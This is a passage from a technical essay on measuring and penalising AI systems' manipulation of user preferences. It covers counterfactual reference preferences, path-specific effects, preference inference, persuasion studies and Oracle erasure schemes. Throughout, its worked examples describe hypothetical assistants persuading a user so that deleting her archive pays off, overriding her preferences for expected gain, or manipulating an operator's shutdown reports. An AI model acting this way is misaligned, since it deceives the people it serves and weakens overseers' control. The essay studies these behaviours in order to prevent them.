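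Even with this limit, removing only the agent sometimes gives the wrong answer. Suppose that Dana's assistant and an unrelated AI system both send her one-sided messages in the same week, and that either set would have brought her down to 0.1. If the designer removes only the assistant's messages, her reference weight is still 0.1. Removing only the other system's messages gives the same result, so neither system receives a shift penalty and both may treat the archive as nearly worthless. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. Lukes holds that both parties have exercised power in such cases, and that the relevant counterfactual removes one party "together with any other sufficient conditions". Removing both sets of messages restores 0.7. This doesn't restart the regress, because the designer has no reason to remove influences that weren't sufficient for this change. Identifying the sufficient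 ones is still difficult, and Lukes leaves that problem aside.

What counts as one agent also matters. Suppose a company replaces the assistant every year, and each version lowers Dana's weight by 0.1. If every version starts with a new reference, Dana's weight is never more than 0.1 from the current one. After four versions, her weight has fallen from 0.7 to 0.3, and the fifth can delete the archive for a net gain of 1. This is the same weakness that the stepwise reference has, but over years. The designer should therefore remove the influence of all the developer's systems together, including any that work alongside the assistant. Otherwise one system could persuade Dana and another could delete her files.

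This rule seems the best answer to the historical regress. It removes influence that the developer controls and could otherwise benefit from, and it doesn't require the designer to find a Dana whom nobody has influenced. However, the developer can still benefit from manipulation by strangers. In the table above, the backup company's adverts protect the archive, but a different company's adverts might have exposed it.

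Neither a date nor a limit on responsibility settles which influences are legitimate. To decide this, a designer could use a *publicly agreed standard*, such as a published rule that assistants must not exploit a user's grief or conceal a known fact that would change the user's decision. A public body would choose the standard, so the developer wouldn't be judging its own product. The body could revise the standard openly when people find cases it handles badly. This is close to Lukes's suggestion that democratic participation helps people choose independently of those with power over them.

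The public can be influenced too, and the case of Gary suggests how this might happen unnoticed. US Steel's reputation kept pollution off the city's agenda for years, and when the city finally passed an ordinance, the company influenced its content without acting. Crenson compared 51 American cities and found that pollution tended not to become a major issue where industry had a reputation for power. An agreed standard on AI influence could likewise omit the practices that matter most to powerful developers, so a designer shouldn't treat an omission as evidence that the public accepts the practice. And if citizens use AI systems to learn about the proposed rules, those systems may influence the standard that later applies to them.

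### Agreement across all reachable preferences

The remaining rule is the test of unambiguous desirability described earlier. A policy $\pi$ passes only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward according to $R_\theta$.

Giving each version of a person a veto tends to lead to inaction. Each time the AI shows Bob a conspiracy theory, natural Bob's total falls by 110 compared with leaving him alone, while influenced Bob's total rises by 200. Natural Bob can veto this even though influenced Bob gains more than he loses. Tired Diana can likewise veto every nudge.

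Inaction always passes, because it ties with itself. Every other policy has to satisfy one condition for each version of the person, so adding versions can only rule policies out. The set $\Theta$ includes every version that the agent *could* produce, whether or not it ever does, so a more persuasive agent has more conditions to satisfy. Compressing Dana's archive without losing anything passed this test earlier. But if the assistant could convince her that compression ruins files, compression fails because that version of Dana would object, even though the assistant would never try to convince her. An AI that could give people almost any values would have to do nothing whenever some reachable version of the person preferred inaction. Adding an ideally reflective Dana wouldn't solve this, because it would only add another condition.

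Unanimity doesn't rule out every worrying kind of influence. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but would like to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, so that he drinks two. This policy passes the unanimity rule because every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one. But anxious Charlie rates his situation at −5, while the original Charlie rated it at −1. The rule doesn't capture this difference because it compares the two policies separately for each version and never compares how the versions feel about their own lives. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

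A designer could relax the rule by giving a veto only to versions that the agent could produce by honest means. That would help with compression, but it requires a standard for honesty. The designer could instead require agreement among a short list of references that follow from the stopping rules. In Dana's case, removing this assistant gives a weight of 0.7, and removing both of the developer's versions gives 0.8. At either weight, the assistant should leave the archive alone.

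If the references on the list disagree about deleting an archive, defaulting to inaction does little harm, because the assistant can still delete it next year. But the same default would defeat much of the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot, which people use because they want to change. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when a system has no unambiguously good action available, its designers should consider whether to build it at all.

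## Why behaviour does not reveal the counterfactual preferences

After deciding which influences to remove, the designer still has to estimate the reference weight. The value of 0.7 used so far was assumed for the example. For a real user like Dana, the designer would have records of what she and other users did, and perhaps results from some experiments. A quantity is *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions together leave only one possible value for it.

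Behaviour alone doesn't identify Dana's reference preferences, for three reasons. Nobody observes how Dana would have behaved without the assistant's influence. Even if somebody did, her behaviour wouldn't settle what she wanted. And some versions of the penalty depend jointly on the influenced and the uninfluenced Dana, and no experiment can show both at once.

### One Dana and many users

Suppose a developer runs a trial in which a random half of users get the one-sided messages and the other half get an assistant that stays silent. Suppose also that each user either wants to keep her archive, with a weight of 0.7, or hardly cares about it, with a weight of 0.1. Two thirds of the users with the silent assistant want to keep their archives, compared with one third of those who get the messages. The trial therefore shows that the messages lower the average weight from 0.5 to 0.3.

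Dana got the messages and her weight is now 0.1, but the trial doesn't show what her weight would have been without them. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) constructs two models that fit results like these equally well. Each model, when applied to the archive, divides users into three types of equal size.

| Type of user | Model 1, left alone | Model 1, after messages | Model 2, left alone | Model 2, after messages |
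| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Hardly cares | Wants to keep | Wants to keep | Wants to keep |
| B | Wants to keep | Hardly cares | Wants to keep | Hardly cares |
| C | Wants to keep | Hardly cares | Hardly cares | Hardly cares |

Dana must be type B or C. In model 1, both types would have wanted to keep the archive, so her reference weight is 0.7. In model 2, only type B would have wanted to keep it, so there is an even chance that the messages made no difference to her. Her expected reference weight is then 0.4, and at that weight the assistant neither gains nor loses by deleting the archive. A larger trial wouldn't show which model is right, because both predict the same results for every possible experiment.

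In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) calls questions like this *cross-world* because they combine what happened after one action with what would have happened after another. Critics object that answering them requires assumptions that no experiment could test, even in principle. The measure of counterfactual harm discussed earlier has drawn the same criticism.

However, Carey notes that data can often bound a cross-world quantity. In the trial, two thirds of the messaged users hardly care afterwards, but only one third would have hardly cared if left alone. So at least half of the users in Dana's position must have changed their minds. Her expected reference weight is therefore between 0.4 and 0.7, and deleting the archive scores between 0 and −3. These bounds are enough to protect the archive. They wouldn't be enough if deletion earned the assistant 6 units instead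 of 4, because the score would then be between +2 and −1.

The designer can avoid the cross-world question by using only what was known about Dana before the messages. The reference weight is then the average for similar users whom the assistant left alone, 0.5 in this trial. Kanwal and Tran's cap on influence also compares averages, so a designer could in principle estimate it from a trial. But nobody in this example, including Dana, has a reference weight of 0.5, so a designer who uses it will set the penalty too low for users who would have wanted to keep their archives and too high for the rest.

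### The same behaviour, many preferences

Even if the designer could rerun the month with a silent assistant and watch Dana, they would still have to work out her preferences from her behaviour.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* methods infer a reward function from behaviour. Most assume that people choose the best available action, apart from random noise. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as giving in to temptation or forgetting things. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer without assuming how rational the person is.

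They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which is what she wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns what she wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. If $\pi$ is her policy, a pair fits when

$$p(R) = \pi$$

They make the task as easy as possible by assuming the observer knows $\pi$ perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.

Suppose the assistant asks Dana every morning and evening whether to delete the archive. She always says "keep" in the morning and "delete" in the evening. In the table, +1 means she would rather keep the archive at that time, and −1 means she would rather delete it.

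| How Dana plans | Morning preference | Evening preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She always chooses what she wants | +1 | −1 |
| She chooses well in the morning and badly in the evening | +1 | +1 |
| She chooses badly in the morning and well in the evening | −1 | −1 |
| She acts from habit and wants neither | 0 | 0 |
| She always chooses the opposite of what she wants | −1 | +1 |

Every row predicts the same answers, so watching her for another year wouldn't rule any of them out. More generally, any reward function can be made to fit a person's behaviour by pairing it with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs what the person actually does. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show how large the resulting loss can be. Whatever an agent does on the person's behalf, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

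The obvious response is to prefer simpler explanations, as Occam's razor recommends. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function gives back the behaviour, so a program for any pair that fits is almost a program for the behaviour too. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But three unhelpful pairs are hardly more complex than the behaviour:

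- A planner that always outputs Dana's behaviour, with a reward of zero for everything.
- A planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever Dana in fact does and 0 for anything else.
- The second pair with both parts reversed, so that she gets a negative reward for what she does and always picks the worst action.

These correspond to the fourth, first and fifth rows of the table, and they are among the simplest pairs that fit.

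The second and third rows are more plausible accounts of a person, but we can't use simplicity to choose between them either. Reversing both the planner and the reward function turns one row into the other, and this adds very little to the length of a program. Yet Dana always wants to keep the archive in one row and always wants to delete it in the other.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the account most people would find reasonable is more complex than the three unhelpful ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each choice. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people must include that difference. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the rest depends on using a reasonable programming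 language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest. Nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

People nevertheless guess each other's preferences all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared *normative assumptions* about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Most of us would pick the second row if we knew that Dana was exhausted in the evenings. But we would be assuming that tired people choose badly, which her answers alone don't establish. Such judgements vary between cultures, and even a person's assessment of her own values can change with the order of the questions.

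The result shows that the designer has to supply some assumptions, not that inferring preferences is hopeless. These assumptions only need to be good enough to tell whether Dana's weight is above 0.4.

Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She might want his money, or she might be in love with him and want to flatter him by letting him win. She wants the money if she calls because her cards will probably beat his, and she wants him to win if she calls because his confidence makes her think she will probably lose. An observer who could inspect her reasoning could tell these motives apart if they knew what each part of it referred to, but working that out from a human brain is itself a hard problem.

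### Changed or overridden

The difference between morning and evening could just as well be a difference between before and after the messages. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this case in an appendix. The agent can leave a person alone, or it can put her in a state where she acts to maximize some other reward function that the agent has chosen. They call the second option *overriding* her. If Dana keeps the archive when left alone and deletes it after the messages, three explanations fit:

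| What Dana wants after the messages | Is she still choosing rationally? | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To delete the archive | Yes | Her preferences changed |
| To delete the archive | No | The assistant took over her choices, which by coincidence still match what she wants |
| To keep the archive | No | The assistant overrode her preferences |

If Dana still wanted to keep the archive and still chose rationally, she would have kept it, so her behaviour rules out only that combination. An observer can therefore tell that the messages affected her, but needs a further assumption to tell whether they changed her preference or led her to act against it.

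Given a pair that fits, Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding by *regret*, the gap between the best result the person could have had and the result she gets, measured by $R$. An agent overrides her preferences if it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour leads to high regret. If Dana still values the archive at 0.7, her regret is 7 when she deletes it. If her preferences really changed, her regret is zero. This definition makes overriding precise, but it can't be used to discover $R$, because $R$ is one of its inputs.

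It also lacks a natural zero point. An agent that could make Dana perfectly rational, but leaves her to make her ordinary mistakes, also counts as overriding her. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. Reference preferences supply a zero point by comparing Dana with how she would have been if the assistant had left her alone. In effect, the designer stipulates the last row of the table, but still needs a normative assumption to interpret what the uninfluenced Dana does.

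The designer shouldn't leave the choice of row to the assistant. Suppose an assistant tries to satisfy Dana's preferences and is 95 per cent sure that any change it makes to her would be an override. If it leaves her alone, she gets 7. It could instead give her a new wish that is very easy to satisfy, worth 40 if the wish is genuine, and satisfying this wish would still leave her with 6 by her original preferences. The assistant expects

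$$0.05 \times 40 + 0.95 \times 6 = 7.7$$

so it overrides her. The numbers are invented, but Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point in general. The agent gets to choose the new wish, so it can look for one that pays well enough to outweigh its doubts.

### When Dana affects the score twice

The best version of the outcome penalty described earlier uses Dana's actual weight to predict what she will do with the archive and her reference weight to value the loss. Unfortunately, this makes the penalty impossible to compute from experiments without further assumptions. The diagram has four nodes:

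$$\text{messages} \to \text{Dana} \to \text{archive} \to \text{score}$$

$$\text{Dana} \to \text{score}$$

The arrow from Dana to the archive represents her decision to keep or delete it. The arrow from Dana straight to the score represents her weight, which sets the penalty. The designer wants the messages to have an effect through the top row but not through the bottom arrow. On that arrow, Dana's weight should be what it would have been without the messages. An action's effect through only some of the paths is called a *path-specific effect*.

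Avin and colleagues give a test for whether ideal experiments can determine such an effect. In these experiments, the researcher can set any variable in the diagram to any value, including Dana's preferences. The effect still can't be computed if some variable between the action and the outcome meets all of these conditions:

- An unblocked path leads from the action to the variable.
- An unblocked path leads from the variable to the outcome.
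- A blocked path also leads from the variable to the outcome.

A variable is called a *recanting witness* if it has to take the value it would have with the action along one path and the value it would have without the action along another. Dana is the witness here because she has to delete the archive as someone who read the messages but value it as someone who didn't.

The two models of the trial are both consistent with every experiment, but they give different penalties. Suppose users who want to keep their archives do so and the others delete them, and the designer counts a loss of 7 whenever someone deletes an archive she would otherwise have wanted to keep. In model 1, the messages cause this loss for types B and C, so the average loss is about 4.7. In model 2, they cause it only for type B, because type C would have deleted the archive anyway, so the average is about 2.3, half as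 much. In Avin and colleagues' version, the path-specific probability of a particular outcome is 0 in one model and 1/6 in the other.

Their medical example shows how a small change in the diagram can remove the problem. AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS, can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. A researcher might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. Experiments can't answer this, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. They can answer the same question about painkillers, because in this model headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

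Experiments determine the effect if there is no recanting witness and no hidden factor influences two of the variables in the diagram. Avin and colleagues also show that every effect without a recanting witness is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows leaving the action.

This helps explain the difficulty with Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective over several steps. Cutting the arrow from the assistant's messages to Dana is harmless because that arrow starts at the action. Cutting the arrow from her files to Dana causes a problem because the assistant changes the files, and they affect the reward both directly and through her, which makes them a recanting witness. Keeping that arrow would avoid the problem, but the assistant could then influence Dana through her files again.

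### Relying on a model of the manipulation

An agent might try to avoid these problems by modelling how its own manipulation distorts what people say and correcting for the distortion. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give an example of how badly this can go. Their agent uses *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, meaning it tries to maximize a person's utility while learning what she wants from her behaviour.

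An operator wants one of three options, numbered 0, 1 and 2, each with equal probability. Option 0 is for the agent to shut down. The operator reports her choice, and the agent then picks an option. Her report is accurate unless the agent manipulates her. Manipulation shifts the report up by one in one model and by two in the other, with 0 following 2. It also brings some benefit of its own, so an agent that knows the size of the shift does best by manipulating her and then decoding her report.

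| What the agent does | Utility if reports shift by one | Utility if reports shift by two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulates and corrects for a shift of one | More than 2/3 | −2/3 |
| Manipulates and corrects for a shift of two | −2/3 | More than 2/3 |
| Doesn't manipulate and follows the report | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The agent picks whichever correction it thinks more likely to be right and expects to do well. If it is wrong, Carey and Everitt put its utility at −2/3, which is worse than the 0 it would get by shutting down. The utility function printed in Carey's thesis gives 0 for this case, but that is still less than the 2/3 the agent could have got by following an honest report.

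The agent can't detect the mistake from the reports. All three preferences are equally likely, so all three reports are equally likely after manipulation, whichever model is true. Honest reports don't help either, because the models differ only in what manipulation does. The agent would need another source of information about what the operator wanted. An agent that doesn't manipulate the operator needs no model of the distortion.

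Such behaviour is harder to guarantee in general. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent won't harm its user on average if it obeys shutdown requests, can always be shut down without harm, and keeps the user *vigilant*, meaning that she asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse for her according to her true utility function. Nayebi objects that the reliance on this function limits the approach's practical use. Carey and Everitt accept that designers won't have the function, and point out that a designer who did could have the agent maximize it.

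### Assumptions that would settle the answer

Each of the following assumptions removes part of the ambiguity. The checks can show that an assumption is false, but they cannot fully confirm that it is true.

| Assumption | What it settles | How to check it | What the check can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The two groups in the trial were alike and didn't influence each other | The average weight without the messages | Assign users at random, compare their earlier records and look for contact between the groups | Contact that nobody recorded |
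| The messages never make anyone more attached to her archive | Which of the two models is right | Look for groups of users whose attachment rises | A few such users in a group whose average falls |
| The messages lower everyone's weight by the same amount | Dana's own reference weight | See whether weights are equally spread out in both groups | Different individual shifts that leave the spread unchanged |
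| The effect of the messages wears off completely | Dana's own weight, observed later | Silence the assistant and see whether her weight levels off | A lasting effect that her own drift happens to hide |
| Dana chooses well in certain conditions, such as when rested | Which preferences her choices express | Ask her in advance and compare her answer with other people's judgement | A mistake that everyone shares |
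| No variable is a recanting witness, and no hidden factor affects two variables | The path-specific effect | Inspect the diagram and test its arrows by experiment | Weak arrows and unmeasured factors |

The second assumption rules out model 1, in which type A users become more attached to their archives because of the messages. Dana's expected reference weight is then 0.4, and the average loss is 2.3. The third assumption applies when weights can take any value. If the messages lower every weight by 0.6 and Dana's is now 0.1, it would have been 0.7 without them. Either assumption also determines the path-specific effect, even though Dana is a recanting witness, because it specifies how each person's two responses are related.

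Avin and colleagues mention another exception. If every relationship in a model is linear, a designer can work out the effect along each path separately. This doesn't help with the outcome penalty, because it multiplies Dana's weight by the loss of the archive.

The assumption about when Dana chooses well differs from the others because it is partly a judgement about what should count as a mistake, so no trial of any size could settle it. As with the choice of how Dana reflects, the designer could use the conditions Dana names in advance and check whether other plausible conditions lead to the same decision.

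A designer can sometimes make an assumption true more easily than test it. If the designer locks the archive for a month, so that neither Dana nor the assistant can delete it, the arrow from Dana to the archive disappears for that month and she is no longer a recanting witness. A randomly chosen period of silence before the first message also lets the designer record how users' weights drift without the assistant's influence. These measures reduce how much the designer has to assume, although they don't reveal what Dana would have wanted after a year without the assistant.

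## Estimating the counterfactual preferences from data

A designer who accepts some of these assumptions can collect data on Dana's reference weight in four main ways. The designer can record preferences before deployment, keep a random group of users away from the assistant, withhold some of its messages, or train a model of how preferences change. These methods depend on different assumptions, so a designer can use one to check another.

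### Recording preferences before deployment

The designer asks Dana about the archive before installing the assistant, ideally in several ways and on several days, and records her answers, which average 0.8. This average estimates her reference weight if her answers reflect what she wants, no earlier version of the assistant has influenced her, and she wouldn't have changed her mind without the assistant. But Dana would have drifted to 0.7 without it, so the estimate needs a correction for drift.

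The wording of the question can also change the answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) studies this with the kind of comparison developers use to train AI systems, in which a person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. In one example, a vehicle loses a point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching a goal. One clip may end with more points while the other shows better driving, so a person could reasonably prefer either, depending on whether she is judging results or decisions.

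The researchers tried three methods of pushing people towards one way of judging. They showed some people the relevant totals, trained others to apply a particular rule, and changed only the question for a third group. The totals and the training brought people's answers close to whichever of the two rules the researchers had chosen. Changing the question also moved the answers, but the effect was significant only for some rules in some settings. Training didn't always carry over to a new task, perhaps because it tired people out.

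Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to change how people expressed their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. That is useful for training AI systems, but it means a recorded weight can change even when the person hasn't. Suppose Dana's answers imply a weight of 0.75 when the designer asks what she would pay to keep the archive, and 0.85 when the designer asks how much she would regret losing it. The designer could ask the same question every time. If the wording adds the same amount to every answer, that amount cancels out of a preference-shift penalty, which depends only on the difference between weights, but not out of an outcome penalty, which uses the weight itself.

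Dana may also answer strategically, since she has a reason to exaggerate if she knows that a high weight will keep the assistant away from her files. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes an experiment in which people listened to songs after learning how the algorithm would use their behaviour. Those who learned that it used the time they spent on each song changed how they used the "like" button, and those who learned that it used likes changed how long they listened. In a later survey, almost half of the participants said they definitely adapted their behaviour on real platforms too. A designer can test for strategic answers by telling only some users how the assistant will use their answers and comparing the two groups. Large differences between groups, wordings or days suggest that the record isn't reliable.

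### Keeping a random group away from the agent

The designer can use a control group to correct for drift. Before the launch, the designer gives some randomly chosen users a silent assistant or none at all. Everyone answers the same questions on the same dates. If the control group's average falls by 0.1 over the period, the designer subtracts 0.1 from Dana's recorded 0.8 and gets 0.7. This assumes that Dana would have drifted as much as the average user.

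It matters that the designer chooses the group before anyone uses the assistant. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which 4,965 American users of X were paid to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved an overall measure of users' policy attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction and made users 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

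Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason for the difference. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. If a designer silences an assistant that Dana has already used for months, her weight may likewise stay at 0.1. Treating 0.1 as her uninfluenced weight would allow the deletion, as the stepwise reference does.

The experiment on X measured opinions and some behaviour, and found no significant effect on which party people identified with. A summary from the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identity may take much longer than several weeks to shift. A short trial could therefore miss slow changes in what people care about most.

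A larger experiment tested a random feed, the reference that Carroll and colleagues used for recommender systems. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with an Indian video platform to replace the personalised feed of about 2 million users with randomly chosen posts, while 6 million others kept the algorithm. Over a month, the random feed led users to see 27 per cent fewer toxic posts and spend 35 per cent less time on the platform. Political attitudes in a follow-up survey did not differ between the groups, and the survey was precise enough to rule out differences of about 5 percentage points.

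Kalra concludes that users mostly act on tastes they already have. The result from X allows another explanation, since all these users had already spent time with the algorithm and its effect on them may have lasted. The experiment only switched the algorithm off, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

It does show two practical problems with control groups. The users who had seen the most toxic posts before the experiment cut back the most on the platform and reported spending more time on others. If many such users leave a control group, the group no longer resembles the one that kept the algorithm. Kalra calculated how much this could have affected the results and found a narrow range. The other problem is that behaviour can be misleading. Users with the random feed became 18 per cent more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one. A designer who inferred preferences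 from that rate might think random posts had given people a taste for toxic ones, when users may just have been picking out the few that suited them.

The timing of the measurement also matters. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) uses a simple model to show why tests run soon after an algorithm change can mislead. A new algorithm changes which users stay, so early results describe a mix of users that won't last.

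### When the control group hears about it anyway

Dana's colleagues may not have the assistant, but they talk to people who do. This is *contamination*, in which the treatment reaches the control group indirectly. Suppose that an uninfluenced user's weight would average $w_0$, that the messages lower it by $e$, and that a fraction $c$ of this effect reaches the control group through conversation. The control group's average is then

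$$w_0 - c\,e$$

With $w_0 = 0.7$ and $e = 0.6$, the control group averages 0.7 if none of the effect reaches it, 0.55 if a quarter does and 0.4 if half does. At 0.4, deleting the archive breaks even. The measured shift also shrinks from 0.6 to 0.3, so at $k = 6$ the preference-shift penalty falls to 1.8 and the assistant gains 1.2 by persuading Dana and then deleting the archive. Contamination therefore makes both penalties too low, especially when the assistant influences whole groups of people.

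Kalra's experiment was well protected against this. Only 1 per cent of the platform's users got the random feed, too few to change what creators made, and users there rarely follow one another. An office where everyone discusses the same clean-up of old files would offer much less protection.

Influence can also spread through a shared algorithm. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that sent users reminders to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment. The platform's algorithm had learned from people's behaviour during the campaign and updated its recommendations. If the same algorithm serves a control group, other users' behaviour may change the recommendations that group gets. A designer would need to stop the control group's system from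 learning from users who have the assistant.

Designers usually deal with contamination through conversation by assigning whole offices or towns instead of individuals. They can also vary how many people in each office have the assistant. Suppose people without it average 0.65 where a quarter of the office has it and 0.6 where half does. Extending the line back to an office where nobody has it gives 0.7. This method assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the share of people who have the assistant, and it stops working once nearly everybody uses such systems at home.

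### Randomised persuasion experiments

A persuasion experiment measures an AI system's influence over minutes instead of months, so contamination is less of a concern. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison with human persuaders so far, with four experiments covering 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with an AI system or a human persuader. The control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

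| Persuader | Average shift compared with a neutral chat |
| --- | --- |
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The debaters after coaching with the AI system | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | About 13 points |

The human debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000, so they had good reasons to try hard. The AI systems lost their advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited the systems to human typing speeds and message lengths.

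A fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI system gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more.

Neither effect lasted well. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, in a follow-up they hadn't preregistered. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again 5 to 10 months after their conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation decision. The experiments provide strong evidence that AI systems can change opinions and small decisions for a short time, but only weak evidence about lasting preferences. They also don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, which matters in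 Dana's case because her assistant writes to her regularly.

The decay makes it hard to choose when to measure a shift. On Dana's scale, 12.9 points is about 0.13 and 1.9 points is about 0.02, so a designer who measures immediately would set the penalty nearly seven times as high as one who waits ten months. The immediate figure is more relevant for an archive, because Dana could delete the archive that afternoon. The later figure is better if the designer is concerned about what kind of person she becomes.

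The choice of reference policy matters here too. The AI systems moved people about 13 points more than a neutral chat did, but only 4.6 points more than a conversation with an elite debater did. A designer who uses a human adviser as the reference would count only the 4.6 points as the system's influence.

These shifts also combine the effect of honest information with the effects of everything else. The AI systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers limited the systems' speed and length. Across persuaders, the number of claims correlated closely with the size of the shift. But inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants seemed largely unable to tell them apart. A designer could isolate the effect of honest information by reusing the earlier comparison with a plain statement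 and giving the control group the same facts.

Dana's assistant might also tailor its messages to her. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports conflicting results from earlier experiments on tailoring. In one, messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, but in a larger one, personalisation had only small benefits. If tailoring works, a trial of standard messages will underestimate how much the assistant can influence Dana.

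### Erasing messages before anyone reads them

The third procedure comes from work on *Oracles*, AI systems that can act only by answering questions. An Oracle that earns reward for accurate predictions may choose a prediction that makes itself come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose hiding a small, random share of its answers from everyone. On these occasions, an automatic system waits to see what happens and rewards the Oracle for accuracy. On all other occasions people read the answer, but the Oracle gets no reward. If $F$ is the quantity to predict and $o$ is the Oracle's answer, the reward is

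$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a *proper scoring rule*, a score with the highest expected value when the Oracle reports its true expectation. One example is $-(F-o)^2$. The Oracle therefore does best by answering $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the value it expects if nobody reads its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If the network's answer is erased, a company earns a fixed profit. If investors see the answer, the company earns 70 per cent of that profit plus 60 per cent of the network's prediction. A company that would earn 6 with the answer erased earns $4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8$ if investors see a prediction of 6. The network learned to predict 6 for this company, which was correct when the answer was erased and wrong when investors saw it. An Oracle rewarded for accuracy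 when investors see its answer would instead have to predict 10.5, the only prediction that would equal the resulting profit.

To adapt this for Dana, the designer has to erase the assistant's messages. Erasing only a prediction about her weight would remove the effect of the prediction, but she would still read about clutter and storage costs. The procedure could work as follows:

1. The assistant writes its message as usual.
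2. A random draw withholds one message in twenty.
3. Dana answers a fixed question about the archive a few days later.
4. The designer trains a separate predictor using only the occasions when the message was withheld.

The designer must be able to score the question, so the effects of wording apply here too. The procedure also assumes that Dana doesn't react to the silence and that nothing replaces the missing message. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second Oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first Oracle would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second Oracle's answer. Similarly, if Dana asks another AI system about storage whenever her own assistant is quiet, the estimate includes that system's influence.

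Withholding one message measures only that message's effect, not the effect of the whole assistant. If the twelfth message never arrives, Dana's weight is 0.15 instead of 0.1. Multiplying the difference by twelve gives the full shift of 0.6 only if every message has the same effect. If any eleven of the twelve would have persuaded her completely, withholding one makes no difference, and the designer would wrongly conclude that the messages have no effect. The designer can detect this problem by withholding runs of different lengths. If withholding three messages has more than three times the effect of withholding one, then multiplying the effect of one message by twelve gives the wrong total.

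Later papers analyse the Oracle's incentives with diagrams. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws two linked copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which nobody does. Only the unread copy affects the reward, so the Oracle has no incentive to influence the copy in which people read its answer. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the erasures happen only in the world that the system imagines while planning. With this variant, Dana would receive every message, but the designer would have no real erasures to learn from, so the estimate would be only as good as the system's model of her.

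### Learning a model of how preferences change

Carroll and colleagues tried the fourth procedure in their 2022 study of recommender systems, an early simulation with no real users. The designer first assumes a *choice model*, a rule for how people choose among the items they see given what they want. A neural network then learns from past records to estimate each user's preferences over time, so that the choice model reproduces her actual choices. For a user whom a recommender has already influenced, a second network estimates her initial preferences from her later choices. The designer can then simulate how those initial preferences would have developed under a different recommender, such as one that picks items at random.

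Each simulated user's preference was a direction on a circle, and users valued items more the closer the items were to that direction. All the preferences started near 130 degrees, then drifted towards whatever users expected their feeds to offer. The researchers also made users choose more predictably in some parts of the circle, which gave a recommender an incentive to shift preferences there. They generated 10,000 records of ten steps each, and used 7,500 to train the networks and 2,500 to check them.

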